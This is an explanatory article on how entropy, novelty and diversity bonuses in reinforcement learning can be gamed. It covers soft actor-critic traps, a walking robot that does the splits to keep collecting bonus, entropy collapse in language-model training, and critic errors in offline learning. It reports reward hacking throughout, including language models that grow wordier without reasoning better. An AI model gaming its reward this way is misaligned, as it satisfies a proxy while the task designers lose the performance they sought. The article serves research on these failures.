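# How entropy bonuses and diversity rewards can be gamed

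## What entropy bonuses, novelty rewards and diversity rewards pay for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Researchers have used this method on games, robots and, since about 2022, large language models. But the system learns only about what it tries. If it finds a passable way of doing the task early on, it tends to repeat that instead of discovering a better one.

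One remedy is to reward a system for trying things. Designers supplement the task's own reward with an entropy bonus for acting randomly, a novelty reward for reaching situations or producing outputs unlike earlier ones, or a diversity reward for outputs that differ from one another. These rewards are a proxy for exploration that leads to better performance, and a system can collect them without performing any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

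### Policies, critics and where rewards come from

The system chooses actions according to its policy, usually a neural network, which gives every available action a probability in each situation, or state. The system draws its next action from those probabilities. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward an action will bring, and then shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. This saves a great deal of trial and error, but it also means that errors in the critic's estimates can mislead the policy.

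*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model is the policy. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. It may come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score whole responses. It may also be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running a program against its tests.

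Much recent work on entropy in language models uses verifiable rewards, often with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO, which doesn't need a critic, samples several answers to the same problem, then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the tokens in the rest.

### Entropy and the bonus for it

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Take each outcome's probability p, multiply it by the natural logarithm of p, add up the results and flip the sign:

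H = −Σ p ln p

A policy that gives four actions a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.386 nats, the maximum for four actions. The entropy falls to about 0.168 nats if one action has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, and to zero if one action has a probability of 1.

The entropy formula contains only probabilities, so the entropy is 0.168 whether the 0.97 is on the best action or the worst. Many of the later problems follow from this.

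The standard way to pay for entropy is the objective that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built their widely used control algorithm around. At every step the policy earns

reward + α × entropy of the policy in that state

and training maximises the expected sum. The coefficient α, often called the temperature, sets the price of randomness. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns.

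For a task with a single step, a short argument gives the best policy exactly. Suppose the policy moves a sliver of probability from action b to action a. The total changes in proportion to the difference between r(a) − α ln p(a) and r(b) − α ln p(b), where r is the reward. At the best policy no such move can gain anything, so r(a) − α ln p(a) must be the same number for every action. Call it c. Rearranging gives

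p(a) = exp((r(a) − c)/α)

so each action's probability is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). The constant c turns out to be the total that the best policy earns, bonus included, and it equals α ln Σ exp(r(a)/α).

For example, if two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 and the entropy weight α is 0.1, the optimal policy is about 22,000 times as likely to take the better action as the worse one, and the bonus hardly matters. With α at 1, the ratio is only 2.72, so the policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Its average reward falls to 0.731, but its entropy of 0.582 nats brings the total to 1.313, compared with 1 for a policy that always takes the better action. The optimal policy gives up about a quarter of the reward because the objective, working as specified, gives more credit for the added randomness.

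The policy depends on the gap between rewards, measured in units of α. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the same α has a tenth of its former effect, which is one reason a value of α that works on one task can fail on another. In tasks with many steps, the critic's estimate of the total reward that follows an action replaces r(a), and that estimate includes future bonuses. Soft actor-critic repeatedly moves the policy towards this exponential form.

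### Why designers pay for randomness

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives about the simplest argument for a random policy. Suppose a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, with probability 0.8 that it is in the left one, and the policy can't remember which jar it opened last time. By the paper's result, the best such policy opens each jar with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of holding the cookie. It opens the left jar two thirds of the time and the right jar one third, and finds the cookie in 1.8 tries on average. A policy that always opens the left jar takes infinitely many tries on average, because in one search out of five it never finds the cookie. An entropy bonus with α at 1 produces the two-thirds policy if the reward for opening a jar is half the logarithm of its chance of holding the cookie.

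So the bonus helps a policy act well when the reward is uncertain. Eysenbach and Levine are much more skeptical of the usual justifications. A policy can be random without an entropy term, so exploration alone doesn't explain why the term belongs in the objective. Many papers also train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it, which suggests that the random one was never the goal. Saying that the bonus smooths the optimisation, they point out, doesn't explain why solving a smooth but wrong problem should give a good answer to the right one.

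The claim that entropy bonuses improve robustness has firmer support. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximising reward plus entropy also maximises a lower bound on performance under a particular set of disturbances to the environment or the reward. They don't claim that it is the best robust method available. However, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, report control problems in which the bonus makes training fail because success requires a precise, low-entropy policy.

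Researchers add entropy and diversity rewards to language model training to counter entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe how a model's entropy falls steeply during training on verifiable rewards, until nearly all the probability is on a few tokens at each position and the model stops finding new lines of reasoning. Suppose a problem has five sound solutions and the model happens to sample two of them. Training makes those two more probable and the other three less probable, so the model is more likely to sample the same two in the next round.

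Jin and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that an entropy bonus can help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. That model was more accurate on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, than the one whose entropy collapsed. They add that the bonus's coefficient is hard to set, because a small one does nothing and a large one makes entropy rise out of control, which researchers call entropy explosion.

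The usual measure of how much variety survives training is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy; pass@64 shows what the model can reach given many tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the typical pattern: pass@1 rises during training while pass@k at high k often falls. When that happens, the model's successes have become more unevenly spread, with surer answers to some problems and none at all to others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a small instance. Training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 went from 0.667 to 0.633. (Those are the figures that 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30 would give, so a single problem may account for the drop. By its own account the experiment cost about three dollars.)

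Pass@k is an imprecise measure of variety, though, because a model that gets better at single answers scores higher on it without becoming more varied. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that a GRPO-trained model's correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording than those of a comparison model, yet neither model consistently scored higher on pass@8 and pass@32 on a set of school arithmetic problems. A fall in pass@64 alongside a rise in pass@1 is decent evidence that a model has lost variety, but a steady pass@64 is little evidence for or against it.

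### Four quantities that come apart

People use "diversity" and "exploration" for at least four different things, and a payment for one of them needn't buy any of the others.

Action entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a given state, not where those choices lead. A robot that jitters its motors at random has high action entropy but may never leave the spot. One that picks a direction at the outset and walks has almost no action entropy after the first step, yet it ends up somewhere new. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy problem with five states, one of which offers three actions that all lead straight back to it. A policy that mostly goes to that state has an average action entropy of 0.910 nats and visits 2.2 distinct states per run, while a policy with an entropy of only 0.263 nats visits 2.95. Taricco wrote both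 policies by hand, so the example shows that a policy can have higher action entropy and still visit fewer states, but not how often this would happen in training.

An output earns a novelty reward only if it differs from earlier outputs. Entropy doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so a policy that keeps picking uniformly at random among the same four actions always has an entropy of 1.386 nats. Diversity within a group depends on how outputs sampled together differ from each other, so a model that returns the same eight varied answers on every run produces a diverse group each time but nothing novel after the first run.

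Token entropy is the language-model version of action entropy, averaged over all the positions in a response. This average can be higher when a model varies only its wording than when it varies its method. Suppose one token in a 200-token solution decides between two methods with equal probability, and every other token is certain. The model produces two different solutions, but the average token entropy is only 0.693/200, or about 0.0035 nats. If the method is fixed and the model instead chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 100 of the positions, the average is 0.347 nats, a hundred times higher, even though there is only one solution. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) therefore reports a separate answer-level entropy, which groups the sampled responses by their final answer and computes the spread over those groups. This separates wording from result, but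 it doesn't distinguish between different routes to the same answer.

Real training runs show the same split. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a vision-language model whose token entropy collapsed during training while its planning phrases, which set out or change a strategy, stayed varied. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the others reflected variations in phrasing. The paper uses its own definition of a planning token to promote a new training method, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the overall pattern.

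High token entropy can even be a bad sign. Across six training objectives and two model sizes, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that failed answers keep higher token entropy than successful ones. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that measuring the entropy of whole responses instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because there are far more wrong responses than right ones, and encouraging a model to spread probability over all possible responses mostly spreads it over errors.

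Token entropy can still be a useful gauge. Jin and colleagues found that it closely tracks the variety of a model's responses during training, but not the model's performance. When they trained on mathematics alone, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy over the course of training ranged from 0.63 on a test of instruction following to −0.89 on a coding test, and was near zero on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

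### The charge that entropy can be gamed

In a review in the journal *Entropy*, Taricco writes that "Entropy can be gamed" and gives several examples. A language model rewarded for high token entropy or long chains of reasoning may become wordier without reasoning better, or stay uncertain about things that don't matter while being overconfident about the final answer. A control system rewarded for diversity may find behaviours that are new but useless. In offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset and can't test actions, a high-entropy policy may put probability on unsupported actions, which rarely appear in the data and whose value the critic can't estimate reliably.

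These claims are plausible, but the review runs no experiments to support them, so they are best read as a list of possible problems to check for. The toy problem is its only calculation, and according to its data statement, the study created and analysed no new data. Taricco also proposes constraints that would tie the bonus to useful outcomes, but these are untested too.

The list also mixes three faults that have different causes, and a fix for one can leave the others untouched.

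Sometimes the objective itself is wrong, because adding the bonus gives bad behaviour a higher total reward than good behaviour. The formula for c shows how this can happen. Where n actions are equally good, the best policy receives their common reward plus α ln n. A situation where the choice of action hardly matters therefore yields the full bonus, and one that requires a single precise action yields almost none. A more capable algorithm makes this fault worse because it finds the bad optimum more reliably.

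With idle randomness, the policy instead earns the bonus by varying choices that don't affect the task, like the synonyms in the 200-token solution. The task reward needn't fall, at least at first. The measured entropy looks healthy throughout, even though the bonus has produced no exploration.

The remaining fault lies in the critic. The bonus pushes the policy towards actions whose value the critic has overestimated, even though the objective may be sensible and the policy that maximises it with true values may be a good one. A system that can act in the world is partly protected, because it tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate, but a system that learns from a fixed dataset never gets that correction.

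A designer can in principle tell whether the objective or the critic is wrong by scoring the misbehaving policy on reward plus bonus, using true rewards instead of the critic's estimates. If that policy still scores higher than the one the designer wanted, the objective is wrong, and more data will not help. To check for idle randomness, the designer can remove the randomness from the suspect places and see whether anything about the task changes.

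## Control: when an action-entropy bonus makes a worse state look better

In a control problem, a policy sets quantities such as steering angles or motor speeds many times a second. In some situations, only a narrow range of actions works. A fast car that is about to leave the road needs a particular combination of steering and braking, whereas a car already in a field gets the same poor result from almost any action. The policy can therefore act more randomly in the field and receive a larger entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can be enough to make driving into the field the best policy under the objective.

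### A toy problem with a good state and a bad one

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the entropy formula integrates over a probability density instead of summing over probabilities. A policy that chooses uniformly from a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is below 1. The entropy bonus therefore becomes a penalty for a sufficiently precise policy.

In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, every action is a number between −1 and 1. The first action earns no reward. It leads to the good state if it is negative and to the bad state otherwise. The second action ends the episode. In the good state, it earns +1 if it is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the range, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent therefore gets the most reward by going to the good state and picking an action near zero.

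The value of a state with the bonus included is its soft value. For a state that is one action from the end, it is α ln ∫ exp(r/α) da, the continuous version of the constant c in the previous section. With α at 1 and no discounting, the two soft values are

good state: ln(0.2 × e^1 + 1.8 × e^−20) ≈ −0.61

bad state: ln(2 × e^−1) ≈ −0.31

so the bad state comes out ahead, even though it pays 2 less.

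The bad state looks better because it allows more entropy, and the risk of losing 20 in the good state contributes almost nothing. In the good state, the optimal policy puts less than a hundred-millionth of its probability outside the safe band, so it receives the +1 practically every time. The penalty matters only because it keeps the policy inside the band, where the entropy is ln 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state, the policy can use the whole range, for an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The entropy difference is ln 10, about 2.30, which is more than the reward difference of 2.

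The good state has the higher soft value only if α ln 10 is less than 2, which means α must be below about 0.87. But a small α isn't safe in general, because Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α, some reward below +1 still gives the bad state the higher soft value. In this problem that reward has to be above 1 − α ln 10, which is about 0.54 when α is 0.2. A smaller α therefore limits how much reward the agent can lose in a single decision, but bonuses add up over time and over controls. If a task needed the same precision from each of four motors, the entropy difference would be 4 ln 10, or about 9.2 nats, at every step.

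All these values come from the true rewards, so the problem is the objective, and a better critic or more data wouldn't fix it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two algorithms on the toy problem. Soft actor-critic (SAC) settled on the bad side. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, ran without an entropy bonus and learned to go to the good state. Using the policies that SAC had learned for the two states and a discount factor of 0.99, they put the value of heading for the good state at −1.696 and for the bad state at −0.485. The ideal policies would give −0.603 and −0.304. One reason for the wider gap is that SAC's policy is roughly a bell curve, which must be much narrower than the safe band to keep its tails out of the −20 region. (The width they report for that curve implies a value nearer −1.2 than −1.696, but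 the order is the same.)

According to the exponential formula, the best policy would go to the bad state about 57% of the time with the ideal values and about 77% with the trained values. Zhang and colleagues report that SAC goes there almost every time. So the objective explains the direction of the error but not its full size. The bell curve probably explains much of the rest, because it has only one peak.

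### Adding the trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a designer could build the toy problem's trap into any problem with continuous actions. The designer picks a state and inserts a new waypoint before each of the states that can follow it. At each waypoint, one range of actions leads to the original next state and another leads to a dead end. The designer chooses the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end.

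These choices can change a waypoint's soft value without changing its value to a policy that only maximises reward. Suppose that carrying on is worth 1 and α is 1. If the range of actions that carries on has a width of 0.2 and the dead end has a very low value, the waypoint's soft value is −0.61, as in the toy problem's good state. If the dead end is instead worth 0.9 and its range has a width of 1.8, the soft value is ln(0.2 × e^1 + 1.8 × e^0.9), or about 1.60. In both cases, a policy that only maximises reward would carry on and receive 1.

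The builder can make any policy entropy-optimal at the chosen state by putting waypoints with high soft values behind the bad actions and waypoints with low soft values behind the good ones. A small extra reward for continuing offsets the delay, so the truly optimal policy stays the same. The builder can also keep the chosen state's soft value constant, so that the rest of the problem is unaffected, and then repeat the construction at every other state. In the resulting problem, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original problem, although the best policy still earns as much as before.

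The proof uses exact soft values and no neural network, so it describes what a maximum-entropy algorithm converges to with a perfect critic, unlike the failures in offline reinforcement learning that come from critic error. But the theorem shows only that such waypoints can be constructed, not how often real tasks contain them.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and a robot dog

To test whether the effect matters in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO on the three tasks with the most demanding dynamics: keeping a fast wheeled vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting its four rotor speeds, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC did much better on the other three: Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing upright and balance; Obstacle2D, in which an agent must get around a wall;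 and Hopper, a standard benchmark with a one-legged robot.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, including how they reuse old experience, so this comparison can't show on its own that the bonus caused the difference. The quadrotor result is a better clue. SAC quickly learned to fly a simplified version, in which two of the rotors produce no thrust and the policy controls only overall thrust and pitch, but it failed every time on the realistic version, which PPO could learn.

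The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained two critics on the same experience. One included future entropy bonuses in its value estimates, as SAC normally does, and the other left them out. The policy followed only the critic with the bonuses. The researchers then picked a moment when the vehicle was about to stray far from the track and mapped how each critic valued different combinations of steering and throttle.

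The critic with the entropy bonuses gave high values to a broad region of actions, and SAC chose an action in the middle of it, which took the vehicle further off the track. The critic without the bonuses gave high values only to a small region where the vehicle steers back and brakes, and PPO had learned to act in that region. Similarly, SAC gave the quadrotor too little thrust to counter gravity, while the critic without the bonuses gave higher values to actions like PPO's, which put more power into the back motor.

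Both critics learned from the same data, so SAC had already gathered enough experience to identify a better action. Its failure is therefore hard to explain as a lack of exploration. However, the maps show only selected moments, so they are better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it happens.

### Collecting the bonus by not finishing

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) found in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that a policy trained with SAC can earn more entropy bonus by not finishing the task, because the bonus stops when the episode ends.

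Yu and colleagues' smallest example is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Only a tenth of the action range moves it right. With α fixed at 0.2, a uniformly random policy earns a bonus of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, per step, so every wasted step brings a net gain of about 0.09. Over nine runs, SAC made hardly any progress, while its critic's value estimates kept rising. When SAC could adjust α during training, it learned the task, but slowly. When Yu and colleagues let the episode continue after the agent reached the right end, the bonus was available there too, and SAC's disadvantage disappeared.

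An entropy coefficient that ends up near zero can still do damage earlier in training, as happened with a two-legged walking robot trained with SAC. The robot could earn a total of 300 by walking to a distant goal, and it lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, it learned to do the splits and stay there. It made no progress, but it didn't fall either, so it kept collecting the entropy bonus until the episode reached its limit of 1,600 steps. The bonus had mostly faded by about 1.2 million training steps because the coefficient, α, was shrinking, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

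Yu and colleagues ran two variants of SAC that differed only in the treatment of entropy in the critic. This isolates the role of entropy better than the comparison with PPO does. Both variants quickly abandoned the splits.

### Repairs

The standard precaution is to tune α automatically. The designer chooses a target for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped on some, but not all, of the tasks where SAC had failed, and that SAC still didn't outperform PPO on them. The algorithm uses the same α in every state, so it can't reduce the bonus at the edge of the track without also reducing it where exploration is useful.

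Yu and colleagues' two variants change what the critic learns. SACZero subtracts a running average from the bonus, so continuing an episode no longer increases the total bonus on average. SACLite removes the bonus from the critic, so the policy still gets some credit for being random in its current state, but none for reaching states where it can be random later.

The toy problem shows why this difference matters. Subtracting the same constant from the good state and the bad state leaves their order unchanged, so SACZero's correction wouldn't help. Under SACLite the critic would value the good state at about +1 and the bad one at −1, and with α still at 1 the exponential formula would send the policy to the good state about 88% of the time. (This is a calculation, not something either paper tested.)

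Across Yu and colleagues' larger set of experiments, SACLite usually matched or beat SAC. It did much better at pushing a box, at picking one up with a robot arm, and on three of eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite. The two performed about equally on the other five and on four standard locomotion tasks. The bonus in the critic does no visible harm on many benchmarks, but it doesn't seem to help much either. Starting with a smaller α was a less reliable fix. It helped SAC on the ordinary walking task but hurt SACLite on a harder version with obstacles and pits, where the extra exploration was apparently needed.

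Zhang and colleagues tried a more selective repair, SAC-AdaEnt, which keeps two critics, one with future bonuses and one without. In each state, it samples several actions from the current policy and compares the values the two critics give them. If the two sets of values are similar enough, the policy update uses the critic with the bonuses. Otherwise it uses the critic without them, which is essentially the update SACLite makes in every state.

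The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report for three versions of SAC. Higher scores are better, so a negative score closer to zero is an improvement.

| Version | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α fixed at 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

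The quadrotor result is the most convincing, because the average loss fell by almost half and the runs became much more consistent. On the vehicle task, the scores vary so much between runs that the improvement is only suggestive. SAC-AdaEnt also kept most of SAC's performance on Hopper, whereas automatic tuning lost about a quarter of it. The same switch improved Soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, so the problem isn't unique to SAC.

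Zhang and colleagues don't present SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics properly requires knowing their values across the whole range of actions in each state. They consider this unrealistic when there are many controls. The comparison is also crude because it measures the angle between the two lists of values. It can rate the lists (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) as almost identical even though they rank the two actions in opposite orders.

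### What the bonus is good for

The same distortion of values helps SAC on the other three tasks. In Obstacle2D, PPO stops at the wall on its way to the goal and becomes less random, until it no longer tries actions that would take it around. SAC's critic raises the value of actions near the ends of the wall, and the policy learns to get past it. In Hopper, SAC leans the robot forward at a point where the plain critic gives a higher value to a more stable pose. The lean leads to faster hopping and more reward later, even though it looks like a mistake at that stage of training.

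Whether the distortion helps depends on where the states that the bonus favours lead. A hopping robot that leans too far can often recover and may discover a better gait, but a vehicle that has left the track at speed may be unable to return.

The other main argument for entropy bonuses is that they make policies more robust. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2021 that the bonuses protect against some disturbances, and they also tested this on simulated robots. In one test, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst small shift in the hole's position. The policy trained without the bonus always took the same route, while the one trained with it took many. Both succeeded almost every time at the smaller shifts, but only the policy trained with the bonus still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. In a navigation test, the policy trained with the bonus acted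 precisely near costly regions and more randomly after passing them. A policy trained with the bonus can therefore still be precise when the reward for precision is large enough.

However, the guarantee gives useful protection only when α is fairly large. When the researchers knocked a puck off course during a pushing task, only the policy trained with the largest α they tried could cope with the bigger knocks. For the guarantee to cover changes in how the environment behaves, a designer also has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one they care about, roughly the logarithm of the original reward plus a term for how unpredictable the environment is.

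The first condition is a problem because a large α also makes the bad state look better in the toy problem. A designer who raises α to protect against disturbances also increases the penalty for precise actions. The toy problem has nothing to protect against, because its reward is fixed and known, unlike the uncertain reward in Eysenbach and Levine's cookie example.

It may also be possible to get much of the robustness without putting the bonus in the critic. Yu and colleagues built a similar navigation task and added an obstacle after training. Over 500 episodes, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46. The best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. They call this evidence preliminary, and one small task isn't conclusive, but the result weakens the case for accepting the distortion in order to get robustness.

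### A decision problem with hand-written policies

Taricco's five-state example from the previous section also shows how much reward a policy can lose by acting randomly in the wrong state. At the start, one action leads to a loop that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and the other leads to a branch with two actions. One of these succeeds and gives a reward of 1, while the other fails and gives none. An episode lasts at most four steps.

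The "reward only" policy enters the useful branch 95% of the time and then picks the successful action 95% of the time, so it succeeds in about 90% of episodes. The "reward + action entropy" policy enters the branch 20% of the time and then chooses at random, so it succeeds in 10%. Their average returns are 0.917 and 0.340. A third policy, meant to represent a bonus for visiting more states, succeeds in 58.5%. The code in the appendix contains the probabilities for all three policies and calculates these results by adding up the possible outcomes.

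The example illustrates the problem but doesn't test it, and Taricco describes its purpose as "not to benchmark an algorithm". But a real bonus could produce something similar. The loop offers three more random choices among three actions, while the useful branch offers one choice between two and then ends the episode. Under the soft-value formula, the loop becomes more attractive than the useful branch once α exceeds about 0.21. With α at 0.38, the entropy-optimal policy enters the loop 80% of the time, as Taricco's does. It usually makes the right choice in the useful branch, though, so it succeeds in about 19% of episodes, compared with 10% for Taricco's.

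## Offline reinforcement learning: randomness where the critic is wrong

In the control problems, an entropy bonus could make a bad policy optimal even with a perfect critic. In offline reinforcement learning, the critic itself is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because its fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records or an advertiser's past bids, shows only what followed the actions somebody took. An entropy bonus still rewards the policy for spreading its choices over all actions, including those missing from the data.

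### Why the critic's errors survive

Each entry in the dataset records a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The critic, written Q(s, a), learns by moving its estimate for the recorded action towards a number called the Bellman target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1, and a′ is the next action. The values of r and s′ come from the dataset, but the algorithm chooses a′, either by searching for the action with the highest estimate or by sampling from the current policy. SAC samples from the policy and includes the entropy bonus, so its target is r + γ (Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)), where π(a′|s′) is the policy's probability of that action. Either method can choose an action that nobody took when the data was collected, and the target then depends on the estimate for that action.

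The critic is a neural network, so it outputs a value for any action. Far from the data, that value depends on how the network extrapolates. If the value is too high, the error enters the target for (s, a), then the targets for the states that lead to s, and so on backwards through the task.

A system that can act would correct the error by trying the overrated action, but an offline system cannot try it. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that algorithms designed to reuse old data perform poorly without such feedback, even when the data comes from expert policies. This can happen with expert data because an expert who keeps choosing the same few good actions leaves most of the others unrecorded.

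### Two routes to an unsupported action

A policy can end up choosing an unsupported action even without an entropy bonus. Suppose 100 unsupported actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about 0, but the highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5. An algorithm that searches for the action with the highest estimate will therefore favor the one the critic overestimates most.

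An entropy bonus moves probability onto actions the dataset doesn't cover, even when the critic ranks all of them below the covered ones. Suppose a single decision has ten actions, and the dataset covers three. Those three have a true value of 1, and the critic estimates them correctly. The other seven have a true value of 0, but the critic estimates 0.8. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate gets a return of 1. The policy that maximizes the critic's estimate plus the entropy bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the critic's estimate and α is the weight on the bonus. With α at 0.5, each covered action has a weight of e^2, or 7.39, and each uncovered action has a weight of e^1.6, or 4.95. The seven uncovered actions together get 61% of the probability, and the expected true return falls to 0.39.

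The table repeats the calculation for other values of α. The soft value here comes from the critic's estimates.

| α | Probability on unsupported actions | The same with an accurate critic | True return | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | about 0% | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.01% | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 1.5% | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 24% | 0.39 | 2.02 |

The soft value rises as the true return falls, so a designer who watched only the critic would think things were going well. Of the 2.02, 1.53 is real under the objective, with 0.39 from reward and 1.14 from the bonus. The other 0.49 is error, and the Bellman target passes it back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fresh error of that size at every step would add up to about 49.

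At α = 0.5 the objective causes part of the loss, because even with an accurate critic, the policy would put 24% of its probability on worthless actions. By the test from the first section, the failure still narrowly counts as a critic error. A policy that chose evenly among the three supported actions would have a true total of 1.55, compared with 1.53 for the learned policy. At α = 0.2 nearly all of the loss comes from the critic.

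A small α isn't reliably safe either, because the result also depends on how many unsupported actions there are. If a robot has six motors and the dataset covers 30% of each motor's range, it covers only 0.07% of the combinations. If the critic again valued the supported combinations at 1 and all the others at 0.8, an α of 0.05 would put 96% of the probability on unsupported combinations, instead of 4%. This is close to a worst case, because real critics don't overrate every unsupported combination equally, and SAC's bell-curve policies can't spread out as freely as the exponential formula prescribes.

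Randomness can also limit the damage from a critic's errors. Suppose the critic estimates the value of one of the seven worthless actions at 1.1 instead of 0.8. A policy that takes the highest estimate picks that action every time and earns nothing, while the policy with α at 0.5 earns 0.36. An entropy bonus gives some protection against one large overestimate but exposes the policy to many small ones.

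### When a wider policy makes the critic worse

The estimates in the ten-action example stay fixed, but in training they keep changing in ways that depend on the policy. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) show this in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a one-state problem with continuous actions between −5 and 5 and reward peaks at −2 and 2. They trained SAC on a fixed dataset of actions between −3 and 0, so it had no data near the peak at 2.

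With α at 0.1, the critic overestimated the value of actions outside the data, but the policy was narrow enough to learn the correct behaviour anyway. With α at 0.15, the policy became so wide early in training that it covered the whole range of actions. The critic's targets then drew on estimates for actions with no data, and the estimates and targets raised each other. The policy stayed wide and drifted to the right, where the estimates were rising, until its behaviour no longer reflected the real rewards.

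Only α differed between the two settings, so this is good evidence that the entropy bonus can trigger the failure. The exact threshold means little for other problems, because the effect of α depends on the size of the rewards.

The toy problem is effectively offline, but the main experiments are off-policy, meaning the algorithm learns from records of its own earlier behaviour and keeps adding new ones. Hussing and colleagues wanted separate training runs to produce similar policies. A high α helps because it pulls every run towards the same uniform policy. Across 18 simulated control tasks, high fixed values of α made the runs more alike, but more of them ended with low returns. Their method, QED, trains two critics side by side and raises α in states where they disagree. At the greatest similarity they measured, the mean return was about 7% lower with a fixed α than with QED.

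They didn't consider plain SAC stable enough for this much entropy, so they added layer normalisation to its critic. This rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them from growing out of control. Citing earlier work, they say that it stops the estimates from diverging when training keeps querying unsupported actions, but doesn't fully solve the problem. That fits the ten-action example, where an estimate of 0.8 does harm without diverging. In the main experiments, SAC with layer normalisation lost more than 10% of its return under the strictest setting of QED, mostly because individual runs failed. An algorithm that also trained its critic on data from a learned model of the environment lost about 5%. They don't report whether layer normalisation would have prevented the failure in the toy problem.

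### What tests on fixed datasets show

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets recorded mostly from simulated robots. In the benchmark's first results, from 2020, unmodified SAC scored close to zero on the locomotion datasets from half-trained policies, and plain imitation of the recorded actions did better. SAC beat imitation on data from random policies, which contain little useful behaviour to imitate.

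This comparison can't show what the entropy bonus contributed, because imitation also lacks a critic and maximisation. The comparison is also dated, since nearly all later offline methods protect the critic or the policy from unsupported actions and score far higher. SAC itself became competitive on the same locomotion datasets once researchers gave it enough critics, and they kept its entropy bonus. More recent work often replaces the bell-curve policy with a diffusion model, which builds an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several separate good choices.

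*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the bonus more directly in one such method by comparing several values of α on D4RL. Positive values worked better than zero, and automatic tuning helped further on the robot-hand and kitchen tasks. The paper's explanation is that entropy increases exploration of new actions and so makes the critic more accurate. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the policy never tries the new actions during training and their value can't be learned from the dataset. Perhaps the bonus instead keeps the policy from dropping good actions that are rare in the data.

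In offline imitation, where the policy learns to match demonstrations, *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern on a simulated four-legged robot. Performance dropped without an entropy term, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 made training steadier, and a large coefficient hindered learning. The same term didn't fix the problems of ValueDICE, an older method.

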